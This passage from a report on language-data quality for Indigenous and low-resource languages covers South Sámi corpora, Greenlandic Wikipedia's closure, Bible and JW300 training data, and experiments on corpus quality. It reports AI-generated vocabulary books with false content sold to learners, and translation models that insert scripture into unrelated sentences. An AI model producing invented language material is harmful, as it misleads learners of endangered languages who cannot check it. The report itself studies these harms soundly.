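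The last cause is translation. Official bodies in Norway and Sweden write mostly in Norwegian and Swedish, and translators produce the South Sámi version, which often follows the original closely. This matters for consent too, because the texts that Wiechetek and colleagues could collect without any agreement were mainly from governments and the Sámi parliaments, and most were translations. They describe these texts as coloured by the source language and not enough for a balanced corpus. For newspapers and books, they had to negotiate with the publishers and writers. In this case at least, a collector who took only the texts that needed no agreement would have ended up with the less natural ones.

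### Norwegian grammar in South Sámi words

Spelling checks miss some errors because every word is spelled correctly. To say "I have red trousers", a South Sámi speaker says *Mov leah rööpses måvhkah*, literally "Mine are red trousers". The owner goes in the genitive, the case that marks possession, and the verb is "to be". Norwegian, Swedish and English use a verb meaning "have", so writers who think in one of those languages look for a matching South Sámi verb and produce *Manne åtnam rööpses måvhkah*, "I own red trousers". According to Wiechetek and colleagues, the community does not want this construction.

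Developers of large models usually expect errors in the text to have little effect, because a model picks up whichever version is more common and correct text should outnumber incorrect text. This works for random slips. If writers use a word 1,000 times and misspell it 90 times, in 30 different ways, the correct spelling is still about 300 times as common as any single wrong one. It works less well for a word that occurs only twice in the whole corpus, and a corpus of 2 million words has many such words. It fails completely when most writers make the same choice, because more text from them reinforces that choice. Wiechetek and colleagues expect the majority-language forms to be the more common ones, though they give no count of how often "own" appears in place of "be".

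Professional translators do this as well. In one South Sámi children's book, a character walks "with big steps". The translator used an adjective and a noun, as in Norwegian, but South Sámi has a single adverb for this, *voepsijeslaakan*. In another book, a character comes through a door. The translator kept the preposition, so the sentence means that the character comes crashing through the door. The idiomatic version uses the word for the door frame and no preposition.

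Languages always borrow from their neighbours, and "I own red trousers" may simply be how many people now write South Sámi. A linguist describing current usage would want those sentences in the corpus, as would someone building a search engine, which has to handle what people actually type. Wiechetek and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that faulty text is useful as a record of variation and for studying errors. Their complaint concerns tools that produce or correct text, such as chatbots and spelling checkers. These tools in effect set a standard for good South Sámi, and a developer cannot learn from a corpus what the language body has decided. In 2009, for example, that body ruled on how to form negative sentences in the past tense. A model trained on texts from before and after the ruling would mix the usage of both periods.

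This seems right to me only to the extent that the community wants the older forms, which is for South Sámi speakers to decide.

### Wikipedia editions without speakers

Wikipedia has more influence on small languages than its size suggests, because developers use it to train both models and language identifiers. Trond Trosterud found native-speaker authors in only 7 of 45 Arctic editions, but that count covers who wrote the articles, not how well they are written. The Inari Sámi figures are a reason not to judge quality by authorship. The Greenlandic edition, however, was clearly bad.

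On 12 September 2025, Wikimedia's language committee accepted the proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. In a comment reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, a committee member described most of the articles as short or unintelligible. The unintelligible text came at first from experimental Greenlandic translation programs and later from tools such as Google Translate. A single active administrator, with academic training in Greenlandic, had been finding and deleting it. The edition had hardly grown in five years, and people in Greenland seemed to dislike the project.

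Greenlandic itself is doing well, with roughly 60,000 speakers. In *Tokenization on Trial*, Ploeger, Saucedo and colleagues (2025) report that people of all ages speak it as their first language and use it for everything from teenagers' text messages to government. Greenland's language secretariat, Oqaasileriffik, offers dictionaries, word lists and a spelling checker. Greenlanders were writing plenty, but hardly any of them wrote for Wikipedia. A developer who used the Greenlandic edition as a sample of the language would therefore have missed the good text that existed elsewhere.

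Ploeger and colleagues wanted Greenlandic text matched with Danish, but the large public collection they looked at had only 291 matched samples, most of them single words. Oqaasileriffik referred them to the government's archive of laws, which holds 2,545 documents. From these they built a corpus of 41,936 matched passages with about 697,000 words of Greenlandic. The corpus has limits, since officials often draft the laws in Danish and legal language is very different from conversation. But human translators produced much of the text, and the numbered clauses made it easy to match the two versions correctly.

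Closing an edition is rare. By December 2026 Wikipedia had 348 active editions and 16 closed ones. Under the committee's decision, whatever is left of the Greenlandic articles moves to the Wikimedia Incubator, where volunteers develop new editions, so that a future group could use them. Closure mostly protects readers and future crawls, because it cannot remove copies that were already made. The Common Crawl snapshots behind FineWeb2 end in April 2024, 17 months before the decision, and still contain any Greenlandic Wikipedia pages they captured.

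A dormant Wikipedia edition can also recover. The edition in Nawat, an Indigenous language spoken mainly in El Salvador, spent 16 years in the Incubator and was dormant for many of them. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that a local group revived it by recruiting contributors and giving them technical training, and that Wikimedia recognised it as a full edition in January 2026. Editions in the Incubator need evidence that the language community wants them, which is a reasonable test but does not measure the quality of the articles.

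### Fake vocabulary books and French in Cree syllabics

Machine-written text also reaches learners directly. Sellers on Amazon and similar sites have offered AI-generated "vocabulary" books for Indigenous languages, full of false information and credited to nonexistent authors. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, a statement Pine wrote with the First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body in British Columbia, and the Endangered Languages Project, a US nonprofit, describes these books. Amazon removed a questionable Plains Cree book after APTN News, an Indigenous broadcaster in Canada, contacted the company.

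Pine argues that false language information does disproportionate harm where few fluent speakers remain. The reason is that a learner of a language with a few dozen elderly speakers may have no chance to discover that a phrasebook's words are invented, and may pass them on to others, whereas someone who buys a fake French phrasebook will soon find out from a French speaker or website. The statement includes no sales figures, so the books may have reached many learners or almost none.

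Pine also mentions garbled emergency information that US federal services sent out in Alaska Native languages, and says people believe a machine translated it. The cause is less clear in this case, because the local news report dates from January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT came out, and a person copying words from a language they could not read might have produced similar text.

In a case that did not involve AI, a social service in Quebec's prison system asked a linguist in late 2023 for help with a short text that its staff thought was in Cree. It was French written in syllabics, the script that many Cree communities use. The staff had pasted the French into an online converter, which changes Roman letters into syllabics without translating them, and had taken the result for a translation. They wanted to include speakers of all five languages in the prison, and they asked the linguist for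 a version in Roman letters because some prisoners could not read syllabics. They were incredulous when the linguist explained the mistake. Nobody knows how many such messages they had already produced for Cree and Naskapi prisoners, who could not have made sense of them.

If messages like these ended up on a web page, a crawler's language identifier would probably label them as Cree, because almost nobody writes French in syllabics. Only a reader of Cree, or a French speaker who thought to sound out the text, would know to remove the page.

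### How machine text gets back into training data

Text of this kind can affect later models through a feedback loop. A developer trains a model on a flawed corpus. People use the model to write articles, translations or books, and some publish the results uncorrected. Crawlers collect these pages, and the next developer trains on them as examples of the language. That developer usually cannot tell which pages a machine wrote, especially if they don't know the language.

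The same amount of machine-written text matters more in a smaller corpus. If a corpus has *h* words written by people and a crawler adds *m* words written by machines, the machine-written share is *m* / (*h* + *m*). One enthusiast with a free translator could post half a million machine-written words, or about 1,000 articles of 500 words each, in a few months.

| Language | Human-written words, million | Share that is machine-written after adding 0.5 million |
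|---|---|---|
| Lule Sámi | 1.18 | 30% |
| South Sámi | 2 | 20% |
| Inari Sámi | 3.16 | 14% |
| North Sámi | 35 | 1.4% |
| Norwegian | 20,000 | 0.0025% |

The table counts all the existing text as human-written, which is nearly true of the Sámi corpora. Machines would have to add 5 billion words of Norwegian to account for 20% of the text in that language.

Machine text can also amplify patterns already present in human text. Suppose the South Sámi corpus contains 1,000 sentences about having something, and 600 of them use the unwanted "own" construction. A translation program that always picks the likelier option will use "own" every time. Half a million words of its output would add about 250 such sentences, raising the share of "own" from 60% to 68%. A second batch of the same size would raise it to 73%, even if people kept writing as before. A model that varied its output in proportion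 to the corpus would leave the share at 60%, so the effect depends on how developers set up their systems. Wiechetek and colleagues expect this feedback loop to shape what future models present as correct South Sámi. They add that people who read a lot of such text may start to write that way too, especially if they seldom hear the language from others.

Parts of this loop have happened in Indigenous languages. People filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia with machine output, and a South Sámi news translation that Wiechetek and colleagues checked contained nonsense words and reversed the meaning of the article. In the final step, a new model gets worse because it trained on an older model's output. Wiechetek and colleagues cite evidence for this from 2023 work on English by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, and infer that the problem must be much worse in smaller languages. There is good reason to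 think so, because the same amount of machine text makes up a larger share of a small corpus, and machine-written English is at least fluent. But a small corpus is easier to protect. Two million words is about twenty long novels, and a few people who know the language could check new additions by hand, which nobody could do for English.

News translation could also bring machine output into training data. Masaana Egede, who runs the Greenlandic newspaper Sermitsiaq, told Polar Journal that, like many Greenlanders, he had thought a computer could never learn the language. The paper now uses an AI tool to translate its Danish articles into Greenlandic. The tool could increase the supply of good Greenlandic text if journalists correct its output before publication. If they stop, one of the best sources of Greenlandic will gradually turn into machine output, which developers may not notice because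 they have good reason to trust the newspaper.

Keeping a record of who wrote each text is a better way to avoid machine text than refusing anything published after, say, 2020. Such a cutoff would exclude most machine text and leave more than enough English to train on, but it would also exclude everything that the revived Nawat Wikipedia group has written since. The builders of the Sámi corpora have authorship records for much of their material because they had to ask the publishers and writers for it.

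## Why is so much of the data Bible translation, and what does it do to models?

Bible translations lack most of the faults of web text. They are in the right language, human translators wrote them, and somebody usually checked the result. For many Indigenous languages, they are also the only long text with a matching version in another language. But they cover a narrow range of subjects, and many exist because missionaries wanted the speakers to give up their own religion.

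### Verses as ready-made sentence pairs

The Bible exists in over 2,000 languages, more than any other book, as Hutchinson points out in *Modeling the Sacred* (2024). Churches seeking converts had a reason to translate it into languages in which no commercial publisher would print a book, and Protestants in particular hold that people should hear scripture in a language they understand. SIL International, a US-based organisation that also does linguistic research, is one of the main organisations doing this work.

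The amount of scripture in a language has little to do with how many people speak it. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024) describes New Testaments that IBM's Brazilian laboratory collected in 39 Indigenous languages, 36 of them spoken mainly in Brazil. The collection contains 7,351 verses in Terena and the same number in Paresi. The 2010 census counted 6,314 people who spoke Terena at home on Indigenous land, and 122 who spoke Paresi.

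Verse numbers make these texts unusually easy to use. A program can match a verse in Terena with the same verse in English without any knowledge of either language. *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* (2021) had no parallel Bible for Yorùbá, a major language of Nigeria, so it made one by joining a Nigerian edition to an English one verse by verse. The same method works between any two translations, so 39 New Testaments give 741 language pairs. The Parallel Bible Corpus, a research collection, covers over 1,000 languages.

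Hutchinson searched the main archive of language technology papers for "bible" in 2023 and got between 1,920 and 3,890 results, depending on the attempt. Of the 88 relevant papers in a sample, 48% dealt with at least one Indigenous language. Scripture also gets into training data without anyone choosing it. The MADLAD-400 paper reports significant amounts of Bible text in the data for 141 of the 498 languages inspected.

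### What models learn from scripture

A translation model trained on parallel Bibles will learn to translate "arise!" and "Cain fought with Abel" (Hutchinson's examples), but not ideas specific to the speakers' own culture. The New Testament also has no word for a phone or a vaccine, and few for the animals of a Brazilian forest. Because Bible texts are translated, they may contain foreign sentence patterns, a risk they share with South Sámi government texts. Domingues, Pinhanez and colleagues (2024) add in *Quantifying the Ethical Dilemma of Using Culturally Toxic Training Data* that non-specialists produced some of the Brazilian translations, which contain linguistic errors.

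Training on scripture also hurts language identifiers, which often learn small languages from it. Pinhanez and colleagues describe identifiers for seven Brazilian Indigenous languages, trained only on Bibles. The identifiers' accuracy on other kinds of text ranged from 37.3% to 91.7% across test sets that contained only Indigenous languages. They did much worse when the team mixed in large amounts of text in more common languages, as on the real web.

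GlotLID, the language identifier used to build FineWeb2, tends to favour religious pages, according to Ortiz Suarez and colleagues. This may partly explain why scripture takes up so much of FineWeb2's smaller corpora. Penedo and colleagues found that Bible sites supply a large part of the text in many of the smaller languages, while Wikipedia supplies only a small fraction in most languages. Some of this reflects what is available online. But a Bible page in a small language is also likely to get a high confidence score, while a page of football news in the same language may score too low to keep. The FineWeb2 figures don't show how much each cause contributes.

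Training one translation model on Bibles in many languages can also lead it to memorise verses. With 39 New Testaments, each English verse can appear 39 times in the training data as the right answer to 39 different inputs, so a model can do well by storing the verse and recognising when to produce it. Pinhanez and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned (further trained) two existing models on all 39 languages at once. These models reproduced many of their training verses word for word, while models fine-tuned on a single language did not. Both kinds had about the same average scores on new verses, so the averages did not reveal the memorisation.

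### The Guarani Mbya experiments

Domingues and colleagues tested how much scripture helps a model translate ordinary sentences in Guarani Mbya, which between 6,000 and 8,000 people speak in Brazil. They fine-tuned a German-to-English translator that had not been trained on the language, using different combinations of data. The Guarani Mbya New Testament, without the book of Matthew, provided 6,340 verse pairs. Another 3,155 sentence pairs, which they call the dictionary data, came from folk tales, school materials and a dictionary, all compiled by the linguist Robert Dooley.

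They tested nine models on 300 unused sentences from the dictionary sources and on 970 verses of Matthew. The table shows average scores out of 100. BLEU counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human one, and chrF counts shared runs of characters.

| Fine-tuning data | Dictionary test, BLEU | Dictionary test, chrF | Bible test, BLEU | Bible test, chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 12 | 1 | 15 |
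| Guarani Mbya Bible | 7 | 20 | 24 | 46 |
| Bibles in 10 related languages | 4 | 17 | 11 | 32 |
| Bibles in 39 languages | 6 | 19 | 16 | 39 |
| Dictionary data | 11 | 25 | 3 | 21 |
| Guarani Mbya Bible, then dictionary | 15 | 32 | 11 | 35 |
| Bibles in 10 languages, then dictionary | 14 | 29 | 7 | 29 |
| Bibles in 39 languages, then dictionary | 15 | 31 | 8 | 32 |
| Guarani Mbya Bible and dictionary together | 15 | 32 | 28 | 50 |

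The dictionary model beat the Bible model on the dictionary test, despite training on half as many sentence pairs. The test somewhat favours the dictionary model, since the test sentences come from the same tales and dictionary as that model's training data. Still, those sentences are much closer than Matthew to what someone would want to translate. Training on Bibles in other languages did not help.

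Adding scripture to the dictionary data did help, raising BLEU from 11 to 15 and chrF from 25 to 32, but a BLEU of 15 is still poor. A few translations were perfect, but many were useless.

More dictionary sentences would probably have worked as well as the Bible verses. Domingues and colleagues also trained the dictionary model on smaller samples, and going from 1,500 pairs to the full set raised chrF from 20 to 25. If that trend continued, about 2,300 more everyday sentences would bring the same gain as the 6,340 verses. This is a rough estimate from rounded scores, but a community that doesn't want scripture in its translator can use it to judge how many sentences it would need instead. A few speakers could write that many in several weeks.

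### Jesus and the tapirs

Domingues and colleagues call the Bible "culturally toxic" in this setting because of its role in violence against Indigenous peoples in the Americas and their forced conversion. They chose "culturally" because the book is also sacred to millions of people, including members of Indigenous communities. To find out how often biblical language appeared in ordinary translations, they read all 300 of the combined model's outputs on the dictionary test and marked any that sounded biblical.

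They marked 14, or 4.7%, as linked to the Bible. Two mentioned Jesus by name, including one that translated "he killed three tapirs" as "he killed three of the jesus". Another turned a sentence about a stuck foot into "once again he washed his feet". The team says the link is questionable in some of the other cases, such as "bagel of dust". The model trained on scripture alone was far worse. It translated "is your father at home?" as "but what do you want me to do for you".

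At a rate of 4.7%, someone who translated twenty sentences a day would see about one such output a day. The rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the team didn't publish the same count for all 300 outputs of the dictionary model. They marked none of that model's translations in the 15 examples they printed, but one reads "has a lot of faith in him", which a reader looking for scripture might well have marked if the combined model had written it. The count also measures biblical wording, not whether Guarani Mbya speakers would find it offensive.

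All 14 marked outputs were also bad translations, and the best scored 24 on BLEU. The model seems to produce scripture when it cannot translate a sentence, so a better translator would probably do it less. A filter for words such as "Jesus" would catch the two obvious cases and miss most of the others. Domingues and colleagues advise against releasing the combined model to the general public and suggest the dictionary model instead. If a community urgently needs a translator, they would let only people who understand the risk use the combined model, which translates better, and have somebody monitor its output. They leave the decision to the community.

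### Should developers use these translations at all?

*Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager et al., 2023) describes translation as an old instrument of colonial rule and gives SIL's 20th-century Bible translations as an example. Manuel Mager belongs to the community of Zoquipan in Nayarit, Mexico, where Christians using an SIL Bible translation set off an internal conflict. SIL's role is controversial, and Mager and colleagues say that no single statement can sum it up. Many communities were already Christian when they got their translations, and unethical research can still produce material that helps revive a language.

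Hutchinson objects that researchers treat sacred texts as mere data. Papers that describe the Bible mostly mention that it is convenient, large and multilingual, and seldom that it is a religious book. Hutchinson also asks whether a missionary organisation that sells translations to a developer will spend the money on further missions. The human rights scholar Makau Mutua argues that the encounter between missionary religions and Indigenous cultures amounts to cultural genocide. Hutchinson thinks this is right in some cases but may be too strong where communities have combined the religion with their own culture.

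Much of the dispute depends on what the harm is. Developers can measure and reduce errors in which a model inserts biblical words, such as the name Jesus, into unrelated sentences. But if the harm is the use of a text that missionaries brought in to displace a people's religion, reducing errors doesn't address it, and developers would have to ask the people concerned whether they object.

The IBM group's rule deals mainly with the first kind of harm. Pinhanez and colleagues allow Bible data in contained laboratory experiments, but not in any deployed system unless the community explicitly agrees. They brief everyone who handles the data, tell the communities that the data and models exist, and release neither publicly. When they took a writing assistant to a Guarani Mbya high school near São Paulo, they built it on the dictionary model. The rule is a sensible precaution, though someone who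 objects to any use of the translations would object to the experiments too. Withholding the data and models also makes the results harder for other researchers to check, since they have to apply for access.

A later study by three members of the group, *Exploring Performance Variations in Finetuned Translators of Ultra-Low Resource Languages* (Gonçalves, Cavalin and Pinhanez, 2025), added no scripture. It fine-tuned Meta's NLLB-200 translation model on 3,319 sentence pairs of Guarani Mbya and 6,699 of Nheengatu, a related language of the Amazon, with the consent of the people who had written the source texts. Translating into Portuguese, the models scored 40.2 on chrF for Guarani Mbya and 66.9 for Nheengatu. The Guarani Mbya score is not comparable with the earlier 32, because the test and the target language were different and NLLB-200 had already been trained on Paraguayan Guarani. But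 it shows that a developer can reach at least 40.2 without adding scripture.

Avoiding missionary sources completely is harder. Meta's researchers list NLLB-200 itself among the projects that used Bible text, and the Guarani Mbya dictionary in both studies comes from SIL's online archive.

Meta has the best evidence that religious training data can be harmless. In 2023 it released speech models for over 1,100 languages, trained on recorded readings of the New Testament. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, the Endangered Languages Project and Pine object that Meta scraped recordings in apparent breach of the supplier's terms. Meta's researchers compared speech recognition models trained on these readings with models trained on people reading Wikipedia articles, having both transcribe the same Wikipedia recordings in 51 languages. The models trained on scripture produced religious words, defined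 as words at least twice as common in the religious data as in general web text, only 0.7 percentage points more often.

The word lists were crude. The English list included "you" and "they", and a Mongolian speaker said most of the Mongolian words were ordinary language. In Persian, where only two of the listed words were religious, the Bible-trained model wrongly produced "Jesus" or "spirit" four times and the other model never did. So the test would probably have caught a large bias but could have missed a small one. It is also weak evidence about translation models, because a speech recogniser has to transcribe the audio, which leaves it less room to produce scripture than a translation model has when it cannot interpret its input. Most of the 51 languages were also large ones, with far more general text available than Guarani Mbya has.

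Meta also consulted Christian ethicists, who concluded that most Christians would not consider the New Testament too sacred to use in machine learning. Their conclusion addresses the concern about offending Christians, but not the objection from Zoquipan.

Some Indigenous communities value these translations, so a developer who refused on principle to use them would also be overriding those communities' wishes. Hutchinson describes communities that have used Bible translations to keep their languages alive. The Anindilyakwa people of Groote Eylandt, in northern Australia, reinterpreted the missions' Christianity in their own way. Recordings of the Bible in Kanien'kéha, the Mohawk language, remain subject to the community's customs about the voices of people who have died, so even a speaker who welcomes the text may not want a company to copy the voice. A Guarani Mbya Christian might be especially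 upset by a machine translation error that says a hunter killed three Jesuses.

### The withdrawal of JW300

For many languages, the largest religious source was JW300, a collection released in 2019 of articles from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, mostly from the magazines *Awake!* and *The Watchtower*. *Contextual Text Embeddings for Twi* (2021) gives its size as 109 million sentences in 343 languages, with 50,000 to 100,000 sentences for a typical low-resource language. A Bible has 8,000 to 30,000 verses, according to *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025), which counts over 100 African languages in JW300. The magazines also covered more subjects than the Bible, but the Twi researchers still found religious bias in models trained on them.

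These researchers described JW300 as free for any non-commercial use. Two years later, a legal audit by a research centre in Nairobi found that the copyright notice on the Jehovah's Witnesses' website prohibited text and data mining. The audit concerned Masakhane, a network of African researchers who had used JW300 to build their first translation models. Masakhane asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission, and the organisation refused. According to the case study *Masakhane*, the network then stopped using the corpus, halted translation projects that depended on it and could not share the models it had already trained. Copyright exceptions in Europe or the United States might have covered the same research, but most African countries have no clear equivalent.

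Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, say the withdrawal of JW300 had a major impact on technology for African languages, though they give no figures. For Yorùbá, JW300 had supplied 459,871 sentence pairs, at least fifteen times as many as a Bible could. Most of the affected languages were low-resource and not necessarily Indigenous, but any small language whose text is mostly magazine articles would face the same loss.

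The refusal came from the publisher, which held the copyright. The languages' speakers had no legal say in that decision or in the researchers' original copying of the site. Masakhane turned to data that communities produce themselves, such as Kencorpus, a collection of data in Kenyan languages. Collecting such data takes longer than downloading a website, but the contributors can choose what to write about.

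## How much does data quality change a model's performance?

Studies disagree on whether fixing errors in a corpus improves the model trained on it. In most of them, the amount of text matters more than how well it is written, provided that most of it is usable. Few of these studies cover Indigenous languages, and several of the best-known ones did not test the models' writing, where speakers would notice errors most.

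### Correlations across 21 languages

Kreutzer and colleagues, who audited the 205 web corpora, also checked whether translations were worse for languages with low-quality corpora. They used an existing 124-language translation model trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. For 21 languages, they had both their own quality ratings and the model's BLEU scores on an earlier version of the FLORES+ test set. The table shows how strongly three properties of the training data correlated with those scores.

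| Property of the corpus | Translating into English | Translating from English |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that are correct | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Number of sentences | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Number of correct sentences | 0.73 | 0.80 |

These are rank correlations. To get the 0.44, list the 21 languages from the cleanest corpus to the dirtiest, list them again from the best translations to the worst, and compare each language's position in the two lists. The result is 1 if the lists are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. If *d* is the difference between a language's two positions and *n* is the number of languages, the formula (without ties) is

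1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Only the order counts, so it makes no difference whether the largest corpus is twice or a thousand times the size of the next.

The number of correct sentences, which is the corpus's size multiplied by the share that are correct, tracked the scores best. Suppose one language has 100,000 sentence pairs, 20% of them correct, and another has 30,000, 90% of them correct. We would expect better translations from the smaller corpus, because it has 27,000 correct pairs and the larger one has only 20,000. Quality alone would be a poor guide, since it would rank a corpus of 500 correct pairs above both. But counting only correct pairs ignores any harm done by the larger corpus's 80,000 incorrect ones.

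None of this proves that bad data caused the bad translations. Larger corpora also tended to be cleaner, with a rank correlation of 0.53 in CCAligned and 0.49 in WikiMatrix. If the figure for these 21 languages was about 0.5, we can estimate how quality would relate to translation scores among languages with equally large corpora:

(0.44 − 0.66 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.66²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.17.

For translation from English, the same calculation gives roughly zero. Even before this adjustment, a correlation as strong as 0.32 would occur by chance about 14% of the time with so few languages. Some languages are also easier for the model because they resemble English or another language that is common in its training data, and these languages may also have cleaner corpora. Separating these causes requires training models on different text in the same language.

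### Worse text, equally good models

In *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022) compared models trained on different corpora of Basque, a minority language of Spain and France. They built a corpus of 423 million tokens from 33 websites with well-written Basque, mostly news. Native speakers who did not know which corpus each document came from rated 66% of its documents as high quality, against less than a third of those in mC4 and CC100, two corpora filtered from Common Crawl. The team then trained the same kind of model on each corpus and tested it on five tasks, such as sorting articles by topic and finding names. Average scores were similar, at 66.5 for the hand-picked corpus, 67.2 for mC4 and 67.9 for CC100. A model trained only on the Basque Wikipedia, which has 66 million tokens and covers a narrower range of subjects, scored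 58.9.

van Noord, Kuzman and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?*, found much the same in other European languages. They hired two linguists per language to rate paragraphs from four corpora. Then they took XLM-R, an existing multilingual model, and trained it further on each corpus in Albanian, Icelandic, Slovenian and Serbo-Croatian. The table gives the share of paragraphs that were fluent text with at most small mistakes, averaged over seven languages, and each model's average rank on four tasks, where 1 is best.

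| Corpus | Fluent paragraphs | Average rank of the model |
|---|---|---|
| MaCoCu | 84.2% | 2.40 |
| OSCAR | 84.1% | 3.05 |
| CC100 | 79.4% | 1.25 |
| mC4 | 63.7% | 2.80 |

CC100 ranked third for quality, but the models trained on it performed best. They also led early in training, when differences in corpus size should have mattered little. However, XLM-R's developers had originally trained it on CC100, which may have helped, though van Noord and colleagues could not explain how. Even among the other three corpora, higher quality brought no clear benefit. OSCAR's models probably ranked low because the corpus is small, since early in training they did about as well as the MaCoCu and mC4 models.

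The tests were also not very sensitive. One of the four tasks was to choose the more plausible of two alternatives. Most models scored between 54% and 61% on it, and guessing would give 50%. In another task, labelling parts of speech, the trained models had nearly the same scores.

### When bad data does harm

The European experiments compared good corpora with fairly good ones. In the languages van Noord and colleagues trained on, at least 56% of the sampled paragraphs in every corpus were fluent. Their linguists found that 164 of 200 sampled paragraphs from the Maltese part of mC4 were in the wrong language, but the team trained no models for Maltese. The training corpora were also large. The smallest was 0.4 gigabytes when compressed, dozens of times as much text as the 2 million words of South Sámi. In that much text, the correct form of a common word can appear thousands of times.

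Neither team tested its models on generating text, and both say that data quality may matter more for that task. A model trained on misspelled articles can still correctly classify an article as being about football, but it will tend to reproduce the misspellings when it generates an article.

Unlike clumsy prose, a bad translation pair gives the model a wrong answer to learn. WikiMatrix paired "The prime minister of the UK is Boris Johnson" with a Dutch sentence saying that the prime minister of the Netherlands is Mark Rutte. Both sentences are well written and in the right language, so neither a spelling checker nor a language identifier would flag the error. A model that learns from many such pairs may produce fluent translations that name the wrong people and places.

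*The Impact of Data Corruption on Named Entity Recognition for Low-resourced Languages* (Fokam and Beukman, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that bad examples actively harm a model's performance. Fokam and Beukman trained models to find people, places, organisations and dates in English and ten African languages, including Hausa, Luo and Wolof, and corrupted the training data in controlled ways. Deleting 90% of the sentences left the models with about 75% of their original performance, while keeping every sentence but removing 90% of the labels left them with just over 10%.

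Both versions had about the same number of correctly labelled names. If the full data had 1,000 names, each version would have about 100. But in the version with missing labels, the other 900 names were still in the text, marked as ordinary words, so the model learned to treat most names as ordinary words. Judging by the number of correct labels alone, we would have expected similar results from the two versions. Swapping labels, so that a person was marked as an organisation, hurt performance slightly more than removing them. Fokam and Beukman damaged only the labels, so the experiment does not show how much misspelled or ungrammatical text would affect performance.

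*MC²* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compared a model trained on automatically converted Mongolian text with one trained on authentic text. Mongolian speakers in China use the traditional vertical script, but most Mongolian text online comes from Mongolia and is in Cyrillic. The team converted Cyrillic text into the traditional script with the only open-source tool available, which makes many mistakes, and trained one model on the result. They trained another on the same amount of text originally written in the traditional script. On unseen text in that script, the second model steadily improved during training, while the first got sharply worse. Some of this gap may not come from conversion errors, because the test text came from the same Chinese websites as the authentic training text. But a model that gets worse with training has clearly learned the wrong thing, and more converted text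 would not have corrected the tool's mistakes because they were consistent.

This suggests that the studies disagree less than they seem to. Cleaning the corpus may not help much if a developer has hundreds of millions of words, most of them fine, and wants a model that sorts or labels text. It should help far more if the corpus is small, its errors are consistent, and the model has to write or translate. Most Indigenous-language projects are closer to the second case, but nobody seems to have tested this in a controlled experiment on an Indigenous language.

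### Cleaning and adding text

Filtering out low-quality text can help when a language has plenty of text. In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), which mainly used English and French, accuracy was 6% higher with the highest-quality data than with the lowest-quality data. For smaller languages, newer experiments mostly show larger gains from adding text than from filtering it.

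In *BYOL*, Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) further trained a small version of Google's Gemma 3 on Chichewa, a widely spoken language of Malawi that is low-resource but not usually classed as Indigenous. They changed the training text one step at a time and averaged the scores on a dozen benchmarks.

| Training text | Average score in Chichewa |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.95 |
| FineWeb2's Chichewa text | 48.77 |
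| The same text, rewritten by a language model | 49.44 |
| Rewritten text plus English | 49.60 |
| Rewritten text plus English and machine-translated Chichewa | 51.82 |

The uncleaned web text raised the score by almost 9 points, and cleaning it added less than 1. Even that small gain is not purely an effect of quality, because the language model that cleaned the text also expanded it. Machine-translated text added another 2.2 points, but most of the benchmarks were also machine-translated, so the trained model may partly have learned to handle that style of Chichewa.

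Zamir and colleagues used the same recipe for Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand, but did not publish a comparison of raw and cleaned text. On a variant of chrF, the 12-billion-parameter model's score for translating Māori into English rose from 46.9 to 53.0, and its score for translating into Māori rose from 36.1 to 49.7. Its reading comprehension score rose from 59.1% to 63.6%, but its score on mathematics questions in Māori fell from 58.4% to 52.0%. The biggest gain was in writing Māori, as we would expect if the European experiments tested the skills that depend least on good data.

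In *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing*, Dhawan, Grant and colleagues (2026) worked on translation from Spanish into three Indigenous languages of South America. They added Spanish picture captions that Meta's NLLB-200 model had translated to the training data.

| Language | Original sentence pairs | Synthetic pairs added | Score before | Score after |
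|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aymara | 6,531 | 29,000 | 26.85 | 30.82 |
| Guarani | 26,032 | 27,051 | 42.00 | 44.00 |
| Quechua | 154,008 | 9,643 | 37.12 | 37.83 |

Aymara had the least text and gained the most. Training on the machine-translated captions brought the output closer to the human translations in the test, but the scores don't measure whether the captions themselves were good Aymara. The team also removed between 2% and 10% of the pairs as noise, but did so in every version of the training data, so the scores can't isolate the effect of filtering.

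Much of the Quechua text in Dhawan and colleagues' data had stray spaces inside words, so that *sinchi* appeared as "sin ch i", a fault any Quechua reader would have spotted. They report that joining the pieces raised the score substantially. But they made the same repair to the reference translations used for marking, so some of the gain may come from fairer marking rather than a better model.

Gonçalves and colleagues say that an earlier translator for Nheengatu, the Amazonian language that IBM's researchers worked on alongside Guarani Mbya, improved considerably after people cleaned its training data by hand. They also tested whether Nheengatu scored so much higher than Guarani Mbya because it had more data. When they cut the Nheengatu training set to 3,319 pairs, the size of the Guarani Mbya set, it still scored 60.0 on chrF into Portuguese, against 40.2 for Guarani Mbya. With only 500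 pairs, Nheengatu scored 41.4. They suspect that the grammar of Guarani Mbya is harder for the model. The Nheengatu test may also have been easier, since its sentences were shorter, averaging 4.6 words against 6.5, and many translations were nearly perfect. Either way, comparing two languages tells us little about data quality, and the 21-language correlations have the same weakness.

*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which covers speech recognition in Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, warns that heavy filtering can remove dialects and rare terms from the data. It recommends keeping difficult recordings if they are correctly transcribed, and having native speakers decide the doubtful cases.

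### A news story in South Sámi

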